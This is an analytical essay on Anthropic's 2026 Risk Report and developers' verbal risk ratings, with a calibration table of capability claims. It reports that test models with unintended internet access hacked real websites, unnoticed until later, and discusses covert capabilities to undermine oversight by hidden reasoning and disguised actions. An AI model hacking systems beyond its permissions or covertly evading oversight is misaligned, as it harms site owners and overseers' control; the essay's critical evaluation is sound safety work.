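Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. A large part of it is about misalignment, meaning roughly that a model works towards things its developer would object to. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic sets out a calculation:

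risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The report uses words rather than numbers for terms in this formula. It calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and says the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If those words mean 1% and 70%, the formula's first and last terms are 1% and 30%, and their product is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 50%, the product is 5%, about seventeen times as much.

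One of Anthropic's main claims is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose without getting caught. In its tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they were doing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

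Giving a number instead of "unlikely" would matter a lot here. Suppose the chance of severe unnoticed misalignment is 1% in a model without covert capabilities and 10% in a model with them. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance that the model has covert capabilities, the overall chance of severe unnoticed misalignment is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, and 2 of those 2.8 percentage points come from the possibility that the model has them. If "unlikely" means 2%, the overall chance is about 1.2%.

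Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but has doubts about the evidence. Anthropic's case depends on the company noticing when a model does something bad. Yet in 141,006 test runs its models had unintended open internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

Verbal ratings can also change without new evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". In the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic (2026) first called the alignment risk "low", then corrected this on 25 June to "very low", to match the body of the document. In August the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release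 stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader who saw only the uncorrected summary and the August report would have thought the rating had stayed the same.

The percentages that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report are test scores. On a measure of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. None of these is the probability that the model can replace a researcher. The closest thing to such a probability in Anthropic's 2026 reports seems to be the survey's "less than 50%".

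### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's August judgement about automated research more directly than any other. The company didn't think its models had reached its threshold, which it had recently reworded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to private data, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, so even this review doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

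In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that these tasks couldn't provide the bound. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement depended partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, so it wasn't a fully independent check.

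METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, written in September and published in November, also uses words rather than numbers. METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit that text before METR approved it. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the same risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

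The thresholds also change. In August Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz points out that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. If a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, he would expect a company to change the line or find some other reason to ignore it. He would also expect a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it hadn't. Acting this way may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes the original claim hard to check afterwards.

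In 2024 Anthropic argued for specifying dangerous test results in advance, because a clear commitment helps a company resist pressure to relax its standards, even if the thresholds are somewhat crude. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds, and the conclusion that risks remained low involved judgement calls because the model had saturated many tests. A fixed list of tests may not be practical when models saturate them this quickly, but without one, nobody can settle the company's claims by a rule it chose beforehand.

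### Calibrated, miscalibrated or unscorable?

The table lists the main verbal claims.

| Date | Model | What the developer said | Belief or precaution | Later or outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Below Anthropic's safety thresholds | Belief | No known retest of this version |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | "On the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats | Belief | Beat 94% of virologists on a written test, but mid-2025 models didn't clearly help beginners in a laboratory |
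| 2025 | OpenAI's models | Not good enough at professional-level hacking puzzles | Belief | OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of them |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No consistent help with the hardest stages of making weapons | Belief | The same laboratory trial fits this |
| 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 | Tested for biological and hacking risks | Neither, since Meta published no results | Nothing to check |
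| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the threshold for biological weapons | Belief | No known retest |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Can't clearly rule out the weapons threshold | Precaution | The trial makes the ability somewhat less likely |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not close to automating research | Belief | METR agrees |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1 | Precaution | None known |
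| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below CB-2 | Belief | None known |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Below the threshold for automated research | Belief | METR finds it plausible that they had crossed it |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 | Belief | None known |
| Late 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as CB-1 | Precaution | None known |

Most of the rows are Anthropic's, partly because it has published so much about its reasoning. Readers can't catch the mistakes of a developer that publishes as little as Meta did about Llama 4. Mowshowitz, who criticises many of Anthropic's arguments, credits the company with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose.

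Developers' estimates can't be scored for calibration. Anthropic put percentages on its Claude 3 claims but never published the outcomes. For Opus 4.6, the outcome is fairly clear, but the only probability is "less than 50%". The other claims have no probabilities, and most have no known outcomes either.

Meta's buffer-overflow tests, Anthropic's RE-Bench scores and Google DeepMind's first score on AI research all came out much lower than later or outside results. This gives some reason to suspect that developers are too confident when they say a model can't do something. But a low score isn't a probability, and a developer could publish one while privately allowing for a large elicitation gap.

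More answers alone wouldn't help much in judging calibration. Suppose each of the table's nine rows of beliefs were a single independent claim. Thorough testing would confirm all nine 39% of the time if each had a 90% chance of being true, and 91% of the time if each had a 99% chance. A perfect record would therefore be only modest evidence for 99% over 90%. Yet whether safeguards are justified can depend on that difference when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability.
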